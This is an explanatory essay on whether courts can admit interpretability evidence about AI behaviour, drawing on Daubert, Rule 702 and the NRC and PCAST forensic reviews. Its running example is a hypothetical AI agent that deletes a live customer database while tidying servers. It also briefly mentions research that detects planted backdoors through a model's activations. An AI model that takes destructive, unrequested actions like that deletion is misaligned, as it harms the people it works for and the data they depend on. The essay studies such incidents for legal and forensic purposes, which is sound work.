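# Interpretability evidence under the Daubert test and the forensic-science validity reviews

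## Interpretability evidence and the Daubert test

Interpretability evidence is a finding about why an AI model behaved as it did, drawn from the model's internal computations. Researchers mostly produce such findings to make models safer or easier to control. After an AI system causes harm, an accident investigator or a court may want them because logs and transcripts record what the system did, but usually not why. In American federal courts, expert testimony about such a finding must satisfy Federal Rule of Evidence 702 and the cases that interpret it, above all *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). No American court appears to have ruled on interpretability evidence yet, so applying the *Daubert* test to it means reasoning from cases about drugs, tires and DNA software.

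Suppose a company lets an AI agent tidy up its servers, the agent deletes the live customer database, and the company sues the developer. The company's expert says she examined the model's internals and found that it represented the database as live just before it issued the delete command. The developer replies that someone at the company had put the database in a folder called "test". If the expert is right, the fault is more serious than confusion over a folder name. But the judge and jury cannot check her claim by looking at the raw data, which are millions of unlabelled numbers, so her account is only as reliable as the method she used to interpret them.

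### What an expert can find inside a model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each point in the text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. Nobody writes these numbers by hand. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Most interpretability methods use activations to produce statements a person can understand.

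The simplest interpretability method is the probe, a small classifier trained to read one concept from a model's activations. For the database case, the expert would collect activations from many transcripts, some with live databases and some with test copies, and train the classifier to tell them apart. She would then run it on the activation from the incident to get a score. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to catalogue the information in activations, from syntactic categories to sentence length. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the mere presence of information. A high score suggests that the activation contained information distinguishing live databases from test copies, but the model may not have used it.

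Claiming to have identified a circuit is more ambitious. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. In one well-known example, the behaviour is supplying the recipient's name at the end of a sentence in which one named person gives something to another. An expert who presents a circuit is describing a mechanism, which is closer to what "why" means in a lawsuit, but she has also made more choices, including which parts of the model to leave out.

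Some newer tools, such as natural language autoencoders (NLAs), describe activations in words. One part of an NLA turns an activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The NLA is scored on how accurately it rebuilds the activation. Jurors can read the output, which makes this the most attractive of the methods for a courtroom and also the easiest to over-trust. A description can contain false statements even when the activation can be rebuilt from it accurately.

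Researchers can also intervene on the model and observe the effect. They can overwrite an activation, switch off a component, or steer the model by pushing its activations in a direction that represents a concept. In resampling, the investigator leaves the internals unchanged and re-runs the model from a chosen point in the transcript, often with the text edited. In the database case, she might rename the folder from "test" to "production" and re-run the agent two hundred times. If the deletions stop, the folder name mattered. Resampling alone shows the model's behaviour rather than the mechanism behind it, but it is an experiment and can test an explanation drawn from a probe or a circuit.

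Training-data attribution estimates which training examples caused a model's behaviour. The methods that Barez and colleagues survey include searching the training data for word-for-word matches with the output, using the model's gradients to calculate how its parameters respond to particular examples, and retraining models on different selections of data. In a suit against a developer, this evidence could matter more than anything found in the model's activations, because the developer chose the training data.

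### From general acceptance to Daubert

For most of the twentieth century, American courts tested novel scientific evidence by whether scientists generally accepted the technique behind it. The test came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of polygraph evidence because the technique had not gained that acceptance. Under *Frye*, a judge could more or less count how many scientists in the field accepted a technique, according to *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the National Academies and the Federal Judicial Center publish for judges. Congress's new Federal Rules of Evidence took effect in 1975. Rule 702 did not mention *Frye*, and lawyers argued for nearly two decades over whether the old test had survived.

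*Daubert* settled the matter for federal courts. The plaintiffs said that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, had caused birth defects when their mothers took it in pregnancy. Their experts relied on animal studies, on the drug's chemical structure and on a reanalysis of earlier epidemiological data, and the trial judge excluded them because scientists did not generally accept those methods as proof of causation. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected general acceptance as the sole test. In its place the Court made the trial judge a gatekeeper, who must find it more likely than not that the expert's method is reliable and that the expert has applied it reliably to the facts. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that this would turn judges into "amateur scientists". To help them, the majority listed five factors:

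1. whether anyone can test the theory or technique, or has tested it;
2. whether it has been through peer review and publication;
3. its known or potential rate of error;
4. whether standards and controls govern its use;
5. how far the relevant scientific community accepts it.

General acceptance, the *Frye* test, is therefore one consideration among several. Many summaries, including the Supreme Court's own in a later case, list four factors and omit standards. In *Daubert*, the Court treated testing as ordinarily a key question. It did not require publication, because sound but innovative work may not have been published yet.

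*United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) shows how the factors apply when expert evidence comes largely from software. Police had found a gun carrying DNA from several people. A program called STRmix calculated a likelihood ratio of 49 million to 1 in favour of the defendant having contributed to the mixture. The trial judge excluded this evidence, and the Sixth Circuit reversed. As the National Academies recount, the appeals court went through the factors. Researchers had tested STRmix on mixtures made in the laboratory. More than fifty peer-reviewed articles discussed it, and people not involved in its development had run two of three studies. STRmix correctly excluded non-contributors 99.1% of the time. An association of forensic laboratories had issued standards for such software, and the FBI used STRmix.

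Of all the evidence in these cases, STRmix is the most similar to an interpretability tool, because it turns data nobody can read by eye into a statement about what happened. Courts admitted STRmix because it had been tested many times on samples whose true answers the testers knew, the kind of support that the 2016 review of forensic science calls foundational validity. The company's expert would need comparable support for her probe. That would be difficult to get, because it is much harder to produce a model whose true reasons for acting are known than to mix known DNA in a tube.

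When *Daubert* went back to the Ninth Circuit, the court added a consideration, which was whether the experts' research had grown out of their ordinary scientific work or been done for the lawsuit. The court excluded the evidence of the plaintiffs' experts, who had done their research for the lawsuit, had not had it reviewed, and had not explained their method. The National Academies note that this concern applies to general causation (whether the drug can cause the defect), since nobody can study the cause of one plaintiff's injury before it happens. The same distinction suits AI incidents. It is fair to expect an expert to use a method that had a track record before the incident, though she can only apply it afterwards. A developer's own interpretability team is harder to place, because its research predates the dispute but its employer is the defendant.

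The proposal to hold AI failure analysis to this standard is older than most of the methods. In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, Baggili and Behzadan (2019) proposed a new branch of digital forensics for collecting and analysing evidence about failures in AI systems. They tied it to *Daubert*, though their list of four factors omits the one on standards. They sorted the evidence by whether it came from the training process and its data, the underlying hardware and software, the application's logs, or the model itself. For evidence from the model, they cited work in which activations revealed hidden backdoors, which are behaviours that somebody has planted in a model and that a trigger sets off. They also listed the unexplainability of AI as an obstacle to the project. Their stated aim was "scientifically indisputable" findings, which is far more than a court requires, since a judge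 can admit an opinion that other competent experts dispute.

### The distance between the data and the opinion

*Daubert* requires expert testimony to "fit" the case as well as be reliable, meaning that it must bear on a fact in dispute. In *Harris v. Remington Arms* (2021), a rifle had gone off when its owner released the safety without touching the trigger. Her expert explained that a bonding agent had hardened in a cold storage room and stuck the safety to the trigger mechanism. Nobody challenged his method, but the court excluded his opinion because the owner had released the safety at other times after taking the rifle out of the same cold room, and it had not fired. An interpretability finding can fail in the same way. If the expert studied a later version of the agent, or ran it without the instructions the company had given it, her result may be sound but concern a different system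 from the one in dispute.

The leading case on overreach is the US Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician in Georgia, had worked for years with his hands and arms in transformer fluid, some of it contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. He had also smoked for about eight years, and he developed small-cell lung cancer. His experts said the PCBs had contributed, and cited studies in which mice exposed to PCBs developed cancer. But the mice were infants, researchers had injected massive doses directly into their abdomens or stomachs, and their cancer was a different type from Joiner's. Four studies of people did not help much either. Researchers who studied an Italian capacitor plant declined to blame exposure there for the lung cancers. The increase in lung cancer in a second study was not statistically significant, a third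 did not mention PCBs, and the subjects of the fourth had also eaten toxic rice oil.

The trial judge excluded the experts, and the US Supreme Court upheld her decision. The Court said that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered" and need not accept an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's own say-so (*ipse dixit*). The Court asked whether the animal studies Joiner's experts cited supported their opinions, not whether animal studies can ever support an expert's opinion, which Joiner had treated as the issue.

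Interpretability results often raise the same problem as the infant-mouse studies in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), because they come from subjects unlike the one in dispute. Researchers often work out a mechanism in a small model, on short and artificial sentences, because they could not work it out in a more realistic setting. An expert who applies the result to a large commercial agent forty pages into a task has to justify that step, and showing that probes work in general will not justify it. Two other cases suggest what would. In *Braun v. Lorillard* (1996), an expert looked for asbestos in lung tissue with a technique he normally used on building materials. The court excluded him because he had never tried it on tissue before the litigation and did not know how specialists test tissue. In *Kennedy v. Collagen* (1998), no study showed that a cosmetic product caused lupus, only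 that it caused similar disorders. The court allowed that expert to testify because published research pointed to a shared mechanism, in which the product induced the antibodies that mark lupus. The equivalent for the database expert would be evidence that her probe detects the same thing in the deployed agent, on long transcripts, as it did where she validated it.

Justice Stevens dissented from this part of *Joiner*. He wrote that the trial judge had rejected the studies one at a time, whereas the experts had relied on all of them together, and that weighing a body of evidence is a normal scientific method. The dispute has persisted. In *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011), the First Circuit accepted an expert who combined several lines of evidence, none of them sufficient alone, to conclude that benzene can cause a rare leukaemia. This approach requires the expert to set out the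 rival explanations, rank them, and look for evidence that distinguishes between them. It is probably the most promising approach for interpretability evidence too. A probe score, a resampling experiment and the agent's own log might together support a conclusion that none could support alone. But combining evidence does not make up for unreliable parts. In the *Zoloft* litigation (2017), the Third Circuit accepted the weighing of evidence as a method and still upheld the exclusion of an expert who had applied its component techniques unreliably.

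### Engineers and craftsmen

An interpretability researcher could not avoid Daubert scrutiny by calling her work engineering, or a skill that comes with practice. The US Supreme Court ruled this out in *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999), a case about a minivan whose rear tire had blown out, killing one passenger. Dennis Carlson, a tire-failure analyst, inspected the tire by sight and touch and blamed a defect. He reasoned that a defect was to blame unless the owner had misused the tire by underinflating or overloading it, and that misuse should leave at least two of four visible signs. The tire was bald in places and had two badly repaired punctures. It also showed all four signs to a limited degree, but Carlson explained each of them away.

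The appeals court thought that *Daubert* covered only science and that Carlson's evidence rested on experience. The US Supreme Court held that the gatekeeping duty covers every kind of expert, because Rule 702 makes no relevant distinction between scientific and technical knowledge. An expert must be as intellectually rigorous in court as practitioners in the field are in their work. According to the official summary of the decision, the question was whether Carlson could reliably determine why this particular tire failed, whatever the merits of visual inspection in general. This matters for anyone explaining a single incident.

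Interpretability analysts should worry about running into Carlson's problem. Much of their work is identifying which internal features are active, labeling them, and deciding which ones matter. If an active feature contradicts an analyst's account and she dismisses it as noise, she needs a rule for doing so that she did not invent for that case.

### Rule 702 as it now stands

Rulemakers wrote these decisions into Rule 702 in 2000 and tightened the wording again with effect from 1 December 2023. Under *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023), in the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified expert may give an opinion if the side offering it shows the court that, more likely than not:

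- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion is one that those methods, reliably applied to the case at hand, can support.

The 2023 amendment spelled out that the burden is on the proponent, because many federal judges had been leaving doubts about an expert's data, or about how she applied her method, to the jury. The committee responsible for the rule called those rulings incorrect. The amendment also reworded the last item to focus on the opinion itself, targeting experts who use a sound method but claim more than it can support. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, an insider's account in the journal *Judicature*, reports that the 2016 forensic-science review persuaded the article's author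 that something had to be done. The National Academies illustrate the problem with a 2018 case in which an expert testified to a phone's precise location, when the technology could place it only within a general area.

This last requirement may be the one that interpretability experts are most likely to violate. An expert may have measured only that "the probe scored this activation higher than 95% of comparison transcripts." A lawyer will want the expert to say that "the model knew that the database was live and deleted it anyway," which infers knowledge, and something like a decision, from a classifier score. A judge following the 2023 text could admit the first statement and exclude the second.

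### Discretion, Frye states and the jury

The US Supreme Court has said that the *Daubert* factors apply "neither necessarily nor exclusively" to every expert, and a trial judge has wide latitude in choosing which to use. If neither side objects, the judge need not make findings under Rule 702. Appeals courts overturn a ruling to admit or exclude testimony only for abuse of discretion. Justice Stevens pointed out in *Joiner* that the Court had not said that admitting the testimony would have been wrong. Two judges could therefore disagree about whether to admit evidence from the same probe, and both rulings could stand.

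Precedent will be a weak guide for a while, because a ruling on one probe in one model may settle little about another. Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, another chapter of the *Reference Manual*, describe the case law on AI as limited. They expect that courts will have to examine each system and its use on the facts at hand even as more decisions arrive, and that methods for explaining AI outputs will keep changing quickly.

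State courts follow their own rules of evidence, and some, including those of New York and Illinois, still use *Frye*, which requires general acceptance in the relevant field. Interpretability evidence could do worse there, because researchers still disagree about what the field's main tools show, and general acceptance would be hard to show. A new method with excellent test results but few users could still be admitted under *Daubert*, where acceptance is one of five factors.

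Admission only lets the jury hear the evidence. The other side can cross-examine the expert, call its own, and argue that her comparison transcripts were badly chosen. Jurors may believe her in part or not at all, since the judge has found only that her opinion is reliable enough to hear, not that it is correct. Exclusion is often more final, because defendants commonly challenge an expert and ask for summary judgment (a ruling without trial) at the same time, arguing that the plaintiff cannot prove causation without the expert. In the tire case, the trial judge excluded Carlson and gave judgment to the manufacturer, so no jury heard why he thought the tire had failed.

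## What the 2009 and 2016 forensic-science reviews require

In *Joiner* and *Kumho Tire*, judges excluded experts who could not justify their reasoning. In criminal trials of the same period, judges routinely let examiners match fingerprints, bullets and bite marks to defendants, although nobody had properly measured how often the examiners were wrong. Two national reviews examined this problem. Congress commissioned the first, *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), from the National Research Council, which conducts studies for the National Academies. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised the White House, produced the second, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). In both interpretability and the methods these reviews criticised, an expert reads a pattern that the jury cannot read,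 usually without being able to say how often such readings are wrong.

### Why courts admitted methods nobody had measured

Police have compared fingerprints for more than a century, and a 1984 Justice Department publication described the method as infallible. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified that the error rate was one in 11 million. According to PCAST, he gave this figure because the FBI had made 11 million identifications in eleven years and knew of only one mistake. The calculation is valid only if the FBI learned of every mistake, but examiners rarely learn the true answer in casework.

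Judges had reasons to accept such claims. Earlier courts had admitted the methods, and excluding them would have upset many prosecutions. In *United States v. Crisp*, a 2003 fingerprint case, the Fourth Circuit welcomed further research but said that waiting for it would "make the best the enemy of the good". The National Research Council added that judges often lack the scientific training and time to evaluate forensic evidence, that prosecutors usually have better access to experts than defendants do, and that appeals courts defer to the trial judge. Some judges also misread *Daubert*. The Supreme Court had called cross-examination the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible" evidence, and according to the National Academies, some judges took this to mean that they should admit shaky evidence and let the jury evaluate it.

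Civil courts were much stricter than criminal courts, probably because both sides can more often hire experts. A company suing over a deleted database would be in civil court, so an interpretability expert may not get the leniency that fingerprint examiners got.

DNA analysis exposed the problem, although early DNA laboratories also had no validated procedure for declaring a match. After a New York court excluded DNA evidence in 1989, scientists from inside and outside forensics worked out reliable procedures, and lawyers could then use DNA to check old convictions. By 2016, DNA testing had exonerated 342 people. Roughly half of their cases involved expert testimony that relied on methods nobody had seriously tested or made invalid claims of accuracy. FBI scientists also used DNA to recheck 80 cases in which the FBI laboratory had found hairs indistinguishable under the microscope. In nine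 of those cases, the hairs came from different people.

The National Research Council concluded that no forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a particular person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. It did not try to evaluate each method in detail. PCAST evaluated six of them in detail, so it had to specify what would count as enough evidence.

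### Foundational validity

PCAST treated matching a crime-scene sample to a suspect as a kind of measurement, and applied the standards that scientists apply to measuring instruments. Its test requires both foundational validity, which means that the method can work, and validity as applied, which means that the expert made it work in the case at hand. PCAST meant these to correspond to Rule 702's requirements of reliable principles and methods and of reliable application, respectively.

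To show foundational validity, the people who rely on a method need two things:

1. a consistent procedure for picking out features, comparing them, and deciding when two samples are similar enough to declare a match;
2. measurements, by more than one independent group, of the method's false positive rate (how often it declares a match between samples from different sources) and its sensitivity (how often it declares a match between samples from the same source).

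The method must also be repeatable, meaning that an examiner gives the same answer when shown the same samples again, and reproducible, meaning that different examiners give the same answer. It need not be perfect, but PCAST said that the false positive rate should certainly be under 5%, and perhaps much lower depending on the use.

PCAST also set conditions for the studies. The samples have to be as poor and as varied as those in real cases, so a court can learn little about smudged fingerprints from a study of clean ones. Nobody in contact with the examiners may know the right answers. The researchers must choose their method of analysis in advance, have no stake in the result, and share their data.

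A match means little without both error measurements. Suppose a method declares a match in 95% of same-source pairs and 50% of different-source pairs. A match would then be only 1.9 times as likely if the defendant were the source as if he were not. Jurors told only that the samples match cannot tell whether the method is this weak or very good.

### Black-box studies, and why experience cannot replace them

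PCAST calls a method objective if its instructions are precise enough for a machine, or a person using little judgement, to follow. Researchers can validate such a method one step at a time. In a subjective method, the examiner decides which features matter and how much similarity is enough. Nobody can inspect those decisions directly, so researchers have to treat the examiner as a black box. They give many examiners many samples whose sources the researchers know, and count the wrong answers.

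PCAST accepted that experience can qualify some experts. A surgeon, for example, can judge from experience whether another surgeon acted properly. But a firearms examiner cannot learn from casework how often two different guns leave similar marks if she seldom finds out which of her matches were mistaken. In one Australian study, 15 dental experts examined six injuries, five of which living victims had confirmed as bites. The experts with more than twenty years' experience tended to disagree most about whether human teeth had made a given mark.

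Training and professional agreement also fail to show that a method works. A person can be well trained in a method that does not work, and practitioners of pseudoscience also have societies, certificates and codes of ethics. The firearms examiners' association had written a "theory of identification" under which an examiner may declare a common origin when two marks are in "sufficient agreement". It defined sufficient agreement as agreement so close that a different origin is a practical impossibility. PCAST objected that this was circular. The FBI Laboratory's answer was circular too, because it defined practical impossibility as "the certitude that exists when there is sufficient agreement".

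### Validity as applied

A sound method can still give a wrong answer in a particular case. PCAST therefore wanted each examiner tested regularly on realistic samples, to show that they get the right answers. Ideally, laboratories would mix these tests into ordinary casework so that examiners would not know which samples were tests. Industry practice fell short of this. The president of the leading testing company had said publicly that "easy tests are favored by the community".

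The examiner must also have followed the method in the case and share her notes so that others can check her work. In court she should report the measured error rates, show that the samples in the studies resemble those in the case, and claim no more than the data support.

PCAST worried most about examiners who see what they expect to see. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, an FBI examiner declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print came from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon who had nothing to do with the attack. The examiner had marked seven features in the print, then reinterpreted five of them to agree better with Mayfield's. FBI scientists later found that in more than 90% of identifications, examiners changed the features they had marked in the crime-scene print after seeing a print that seemed to match. PCAST recommended a simple remedy, which was for examiners to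 record what they see in the unknown print before they look at the suspect's and to document any later change separately.

### The verdicts

Interpreting complex DNA mixtures, which have three or more contributors, can depend heavily on the examiner's judgement, even though DNA analysis has a strong reputation. In a Georgia rape case, two examiners who knew that another suspect had implicated the defendant concluded that they could not exclude him as a contributor. Researchers gave the same DNA data to 17 other examiners without that background. Only one agreed with the original pair, and 12 excluded the defendant. When Texas laboratories changed how they handled mixtures and recalculated old results, the probability of a chance match in one case rose from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36. PCAST rejected the judgement-based approach and gave limited approval to software such as STRmix.

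| Method | Evidence | False positives | Upper 95% bound | PCAST's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA mixtures, by judgement | Examiners disagreed widely on identical data | No valid estimate | None | Not valid |
| DNA mixtures, by software | Tests on mixtures of known composition | Varies with the mixture | None given | Valid for some programs, with three people and at least 20% of the DNA from the minor contributor |
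| Fingerprints | FBI study, 2011 | 6 in 3,628 (1 in 604) | 1 in 306 | Valid, on the two fingerprint studies together |
| Fingerprints | Miami-Dade police study, 2014 | 42 in 995 (1 in 24) | 1 in 18 | As above |
| Firearms | Ames Laboratory study, 2014 | 22 in 1,443 (1 in 66) | 1 in 46 | Not yet valid, for want of a second study |
| Bite marks | A few small, flawed studies | About 1 in 6 in two of them | None given | Far from valid |

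Bite-mark analysis did worst. When 38 certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries, they all agreed in only four cases on whether there was enough evidence to give an opinion. PCAST advised against spending much money on trying to make the method valid.

The firearms verdict is surprising because examiners in the Ames study made false matches at about a third of the rate in the Miami-Dade fingerprint study, yet PCAST passed fingerprint analysis and not firearms analysis. Its reason was that a single study cannot show that a result is reproducible. That is reasonable, but the false-match rates in the two fingerprint studies differ by a factor of 25, and the upper bound from Miami-Dade is above PCAST's own 5% ceiling. The two studies show that fingerprint examiners can be accurate under some conditions, but they do not give a court one error rate to rely on.

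Firearms examiners had pointed to older studies with almost no errors. In most of these, the gun that had fired each test bullet or cartridge was always among the candidates, so an examiner could score perfectly by picking the closest match. Four such studies had two false positives in about 10,200 conclusive answers. In the Ames study, the right gun might be missing, as it might be in a real investigation, and the false-positive rate was 1 in 66. Testing an interpretability tool by asking which of five candidate explanations is right, when one of them always is, would overstate the tool's accuracy in the same way.

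### Working out the bound

The FBI study is the best example of how to report an error rate. In it, 169 examiners each judged 100 pairs of prints. The researchers chose the pairs from different people by searching a database of 58 million prints for close lookalikes, because an innocent person might come under suspicion through such a search. The examiners reached a definite conclusion on these pairs 3,628 times and wrongly declared a match six times, so the estimated false positive rate is about 0.17%.

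A different run of the same study might have produced four errors or nine. PCAST therefore wanted juries to hear the upper 95% bound, which is the highest true rate still reasonably compatible with the result. To find it, suppose that the true rate is *p* and calculate the probability of seeing six errors or fewer:

P(6 or fewer) = Σ C(3628, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)³⁶²⁸⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 6.

The higher the true error rate *p*, the less likely it is that six or fewer errors would occur in 3,628 comparisons. The bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%. Here it is about 0.33%, or 1 in 306, a rate at which one would expect nearly 12 errors in that many comparisons.

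When a study finds no errors at all, the formula becomes simple enough to do by hand. The probability of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. An expert who reports no errors in 100 tests has shown that the error rate is probably below 3%, not that it is zero. With no errors in 10 tests, the exact formula gives a bound of 26%. She would need 299 tests without an error to support a claim of "under 1%".

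The calculation assumes that every comparison is independent and equally likely to go wrong, which is never quite true. In the FBI study, many examiners judged the same pairs, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater than the bound indicates. In the firearms study, five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches. PCAST also wanted each expert to be tested individually, because the average of 1 in 66 overstates the error rate for most of those examiners and greatly understates it for the other five.

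Even a well-measured error rate differs from the probability that a given match is wrong. Examiners in the FBI study declared a match in 92.5% of same-source pairs, so a match was about 560 times as likely for prints from the same person as for similar-looking prints from different people. But if a thousand people could equally well have left the print, and no other evidence points to the defendant, the probability that he left it is only about 36%.

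### Inconclusive answers

Examiners may also answer "inconclusive", and how to count those answers has become a dispute of its own. The Ames study contained 2,178 comparisons between cartridge cases from different guns. Examiners correctly eliminated the gun in 1,421, wrongly declared a match in 22, and called 735 inconclusive. One can get three very different error rates from these numbers:

- 1.0%, if the inconclusive answers count as acceptable (22 of 2,178);
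- 1.5%, if one leaves them out (22 of 1,443);
- 34.8%, if they count as errors (757 of 2,178).

PCAST left inconclusive answers out of its error rates, because an expert who testifies against a defendant has normally reached a definite conclusion. Its example was a method that gives 990 inconclusive answers, 10 false matches and no correct answers in 1,000 tries. Reporting a 1% error rate for that method would be misleading, since every definite answer was wrong.

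Examiners can fairly object to the harshest count because "inconclusive" is sometimes the right answer. A gun may not mark a cartridge clearly enough to be identified or ruled out. Some laboratories also require very strong evidence before ruling a gun out. In one FBI study, examiners called 97% of different-gun comparisons inconclusive and made no false matches. But if inconclusive answers are left out of the count, examiners who know they are being tested can avoid mistakes by declining the hard samples. If they would have given a definite answer on the same samples in a real case, the study understates their errors. The researchers know which gun fired each cartridge, but not whether the marks were good enough for a careful examiner to tell, so the data don't show which inconclusive answers were justified. The sensible course is to publish all three counts and have an independent panel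 grade the samples beforehand.

### Objections and replies

The National District Attorneys Association (2016) wrote to President Obama that it had "substantial concern" about the 2016 review's logic. The FBI (2016) agreed that forensic science should meet high standards, but the Justice Department disputed several of the review's findings. PCAST (2017) responded to its critics with an addendum in January 2017.

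The Justice Department objected that when a second examiner checks a match, one should multiply the two error rates. This would reduce the FBI figure from 1 in 604 to about 1 in 365,000. PCAST replied that multiplying is legitimate only if the two examiners' mistakes are unrelated, and a print that misleads one examiner may well mislead the other. In the Miami-Dade study, second examiners rechecked 15 of the 42 false matches, and none repeated the mistake. That is encouraging, but by the formula above, zero repeats in 15 rechecks is compatible with a repeat rate of up to 18%.

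The department also doubted that the Miami-Dade error rate could apply to the FBI's laboratory, because the laboratory's checks would have revealed that many mistakes. PCAST answered that someone independent should evaluate those checks, and that errors might be more common in real cases than in studies because examiners hear biasing information. On firearms, the department offered a new paper as the missing second study. PCAST interviewed its authors and declined to count it because only 31 examiners had taken part, their comparisons were not independent, and most of the pairs came from guns of different makes, which are much easier to tell apart.

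Some examiners objected to quoting any error rate because nobody can know the rate for a particular case, but doctors report how often diagnostic tests are wrong despite the same difficulty.

In a January 2021 statement, the Justice Department made a more basic objection. It denied that comparing patterns by eye is measurement, and it rejected the claim that such a method can be validated only by black-box studies that meet all of PCAST's conditions. The first point is weak, because a jury needs to know how often examiners are wrong whether or not their work counts as measurement. The second is stronger, because PCAST did not apply its conditions strictly itself. It relied heavily on the FBI's fingerprint study while admitting that the study lacked independent oversight, and it counted the Miami-Dade study before any journal had published it. A judge could reasonably treat the conditions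 as reasons to trust a study more or less, rather than as requirements that it must meet in full.

### What courts have done since

The PCAST review does not bind any court or prosecutor, as Amie Ely of the National Association of Attorneys General pointed out when it appeared. Courts have used it unevenly. In *Gissantaner*, the STRmix case, the defendant's supposed share of the DNA was about 7%, well below the 20% minimum for which PCAST had found good evidence, but the Sixth Circuit still ruled the result admissible. In a 2016 New York murder case, STRmix and a rival program gave different answers on whether the defendant's DNA was in the sample, and the judge excluded the STRmix result.

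Maryland's highest court issued the strictest ruling on firearms evidence, in *Abruquah v. State* (2023). An examiner had testified without qualification that bullets from a killing came from the defendant's revolver. The court held, by four votes to three, that the trial judge should not have allowed this. It found that the research could support testimony that the marks were consistent with that revolver, but not that the bullets had certainly come from it. The court still allowed firearms analysis but limited the expert to what the studies supported, which is close to what PCAST had asked for.

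Federal rulemakers moved in the same direction that year. PCAST had asked them for guidance on forensic testimony and wanted courts to ban claims of "100 percent certainty" or "a reasonable degree of scientific certainty". The committee's note to the 2023 amendment of Rule 702 advises forensic experts to avoid both claims when their method is subjective. The National Academies' 2025 guidance for judges also includes, among the relevant considerations, whether an expert's field is known to reach reliable results for the type of opinion she offers. An interpretability expert may find that question the hardest to answer on cross-examination.

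### How far the comparison carries over to AI models

Much interpretability work is subjective in PCAST's sense, because the analyst selects and labels the features herself. Few researchers have measured how often the resulting explanations are wrong. The analyst could also repeat the mistake made in the Mayfield case. If she already knows that the agent deleted a live database, she may look for features that suggest it knew the database was live, and relabel the ones that do not fit. PCAST's remedy would work here with little change. A colleague who has not been told what the agent did could label the features.

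A probe is partly objective, because once someone has trained it and fixed the threshold, anyone who runs it on the same activation gets the same score. Researchers could validate the objective steps separately and use black-box studies only for the choices people make.

The largest difference is that a model can be copied, re-run and altered. Investigators who have the model, its settings and a full record of the incident can give identical copies to both sides, and each side can run its own resampling experiments. Both sides can then test an explanation on the case in dispute, which examiners of fingerprints, bullets or bite marks cannot do because they cannot repeat the event that left the mark.

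Re-running one incident does not measure the method's error rate. Suppose the expert's explanation correctly predicts the agent's behaviour in 200 re-runs. With *n* = 200, the formula gives an upper bound of 1.5%, but that bound applies only to the explanation of this incident. The method's error rate is how often it gives a wrong explanation across incidents. For that rate, *n* counts incidents, so *n* is 1 and the bound is 95%.

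## Testing whether an interpretability method can be wrong

To count a method's wrong answers, we must first decide what would make an answer wrong. Suppose the developer in the database case hires its own expert, who says the agent "thought the database was a test copy" because of the folder name. If the agent spares databases in folders with other names, she can say this confirms her explanation, but if it deletes them, she can say it thought they were test copies too. No experiment could refute an explanation that fits both results, so it is of no use to a court.

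A testable version would specify where in the model and at what point in the transcript she found the representation of a test copy, what she will change, and what she expects to happen. She might predict that if she swaps in the representation of a live database just before the delete command, the agent will delete the database in fewer than 20 of 100 re-runs, compared with more than 80 without the change. She should write this down before she runs the experiment, as PCAST wanted researchers to choose their method of analysis in advance.

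*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, argues that researchers should treat explanations of AI models as statistical estimates. It asks them to state which questions an explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure errors. They can choose these freely, but the choices affect the result. If the expert compared only "test copy" with "live", she has assumed that one of the two is right, and the court should know this.

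### Four claims that are easy to confuse

When the expert says the agent deleted the database because it represented the database as a test copy, her evidence might support any of four claims.

| Claim | Experiment | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain information about whether the database is a test copy | Train a probe and run it on new transcripts | The probe does no better than it would on a null model |
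| The agent uses this information | Change or remove the information in many transcripts | The agent behaves as before |
| The information helped cause this deletion | Change it in the incident's own transcript, with other possible causes switched off | The agent deletes the database as often as before |
| The agent would not have deleted the database without it | Change it in the incident's transcript and leave everything else in place | The agent still deletes the database |

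A probe supports the claim that a system contains some information, but not the claim that the system uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of unused information from AI and neuroscience. Language models encode linguistic properties that they do not need for the task they learned. In people, researchers can read the category of an object from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

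The evidence must also address whether the agent used the information in the incident at issue. In *Kumho Tire*, the question was why one particular tire had failed. Similarly, an agent that usually checks whether a database is live may have deleted a particular database for another reason.

The last two claims differ when an event has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the company had also told the agent to free disk space at any cost, and that this order alone would have led it to delete a live database. The folder name might still have helped cause the deletion, but the agent would have deleted the database even without it. To find this out, the expert has to run the experiment with and without the order.

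### Null models and the dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with methods that were standard at the time. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict emotional situations. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to match by chance.

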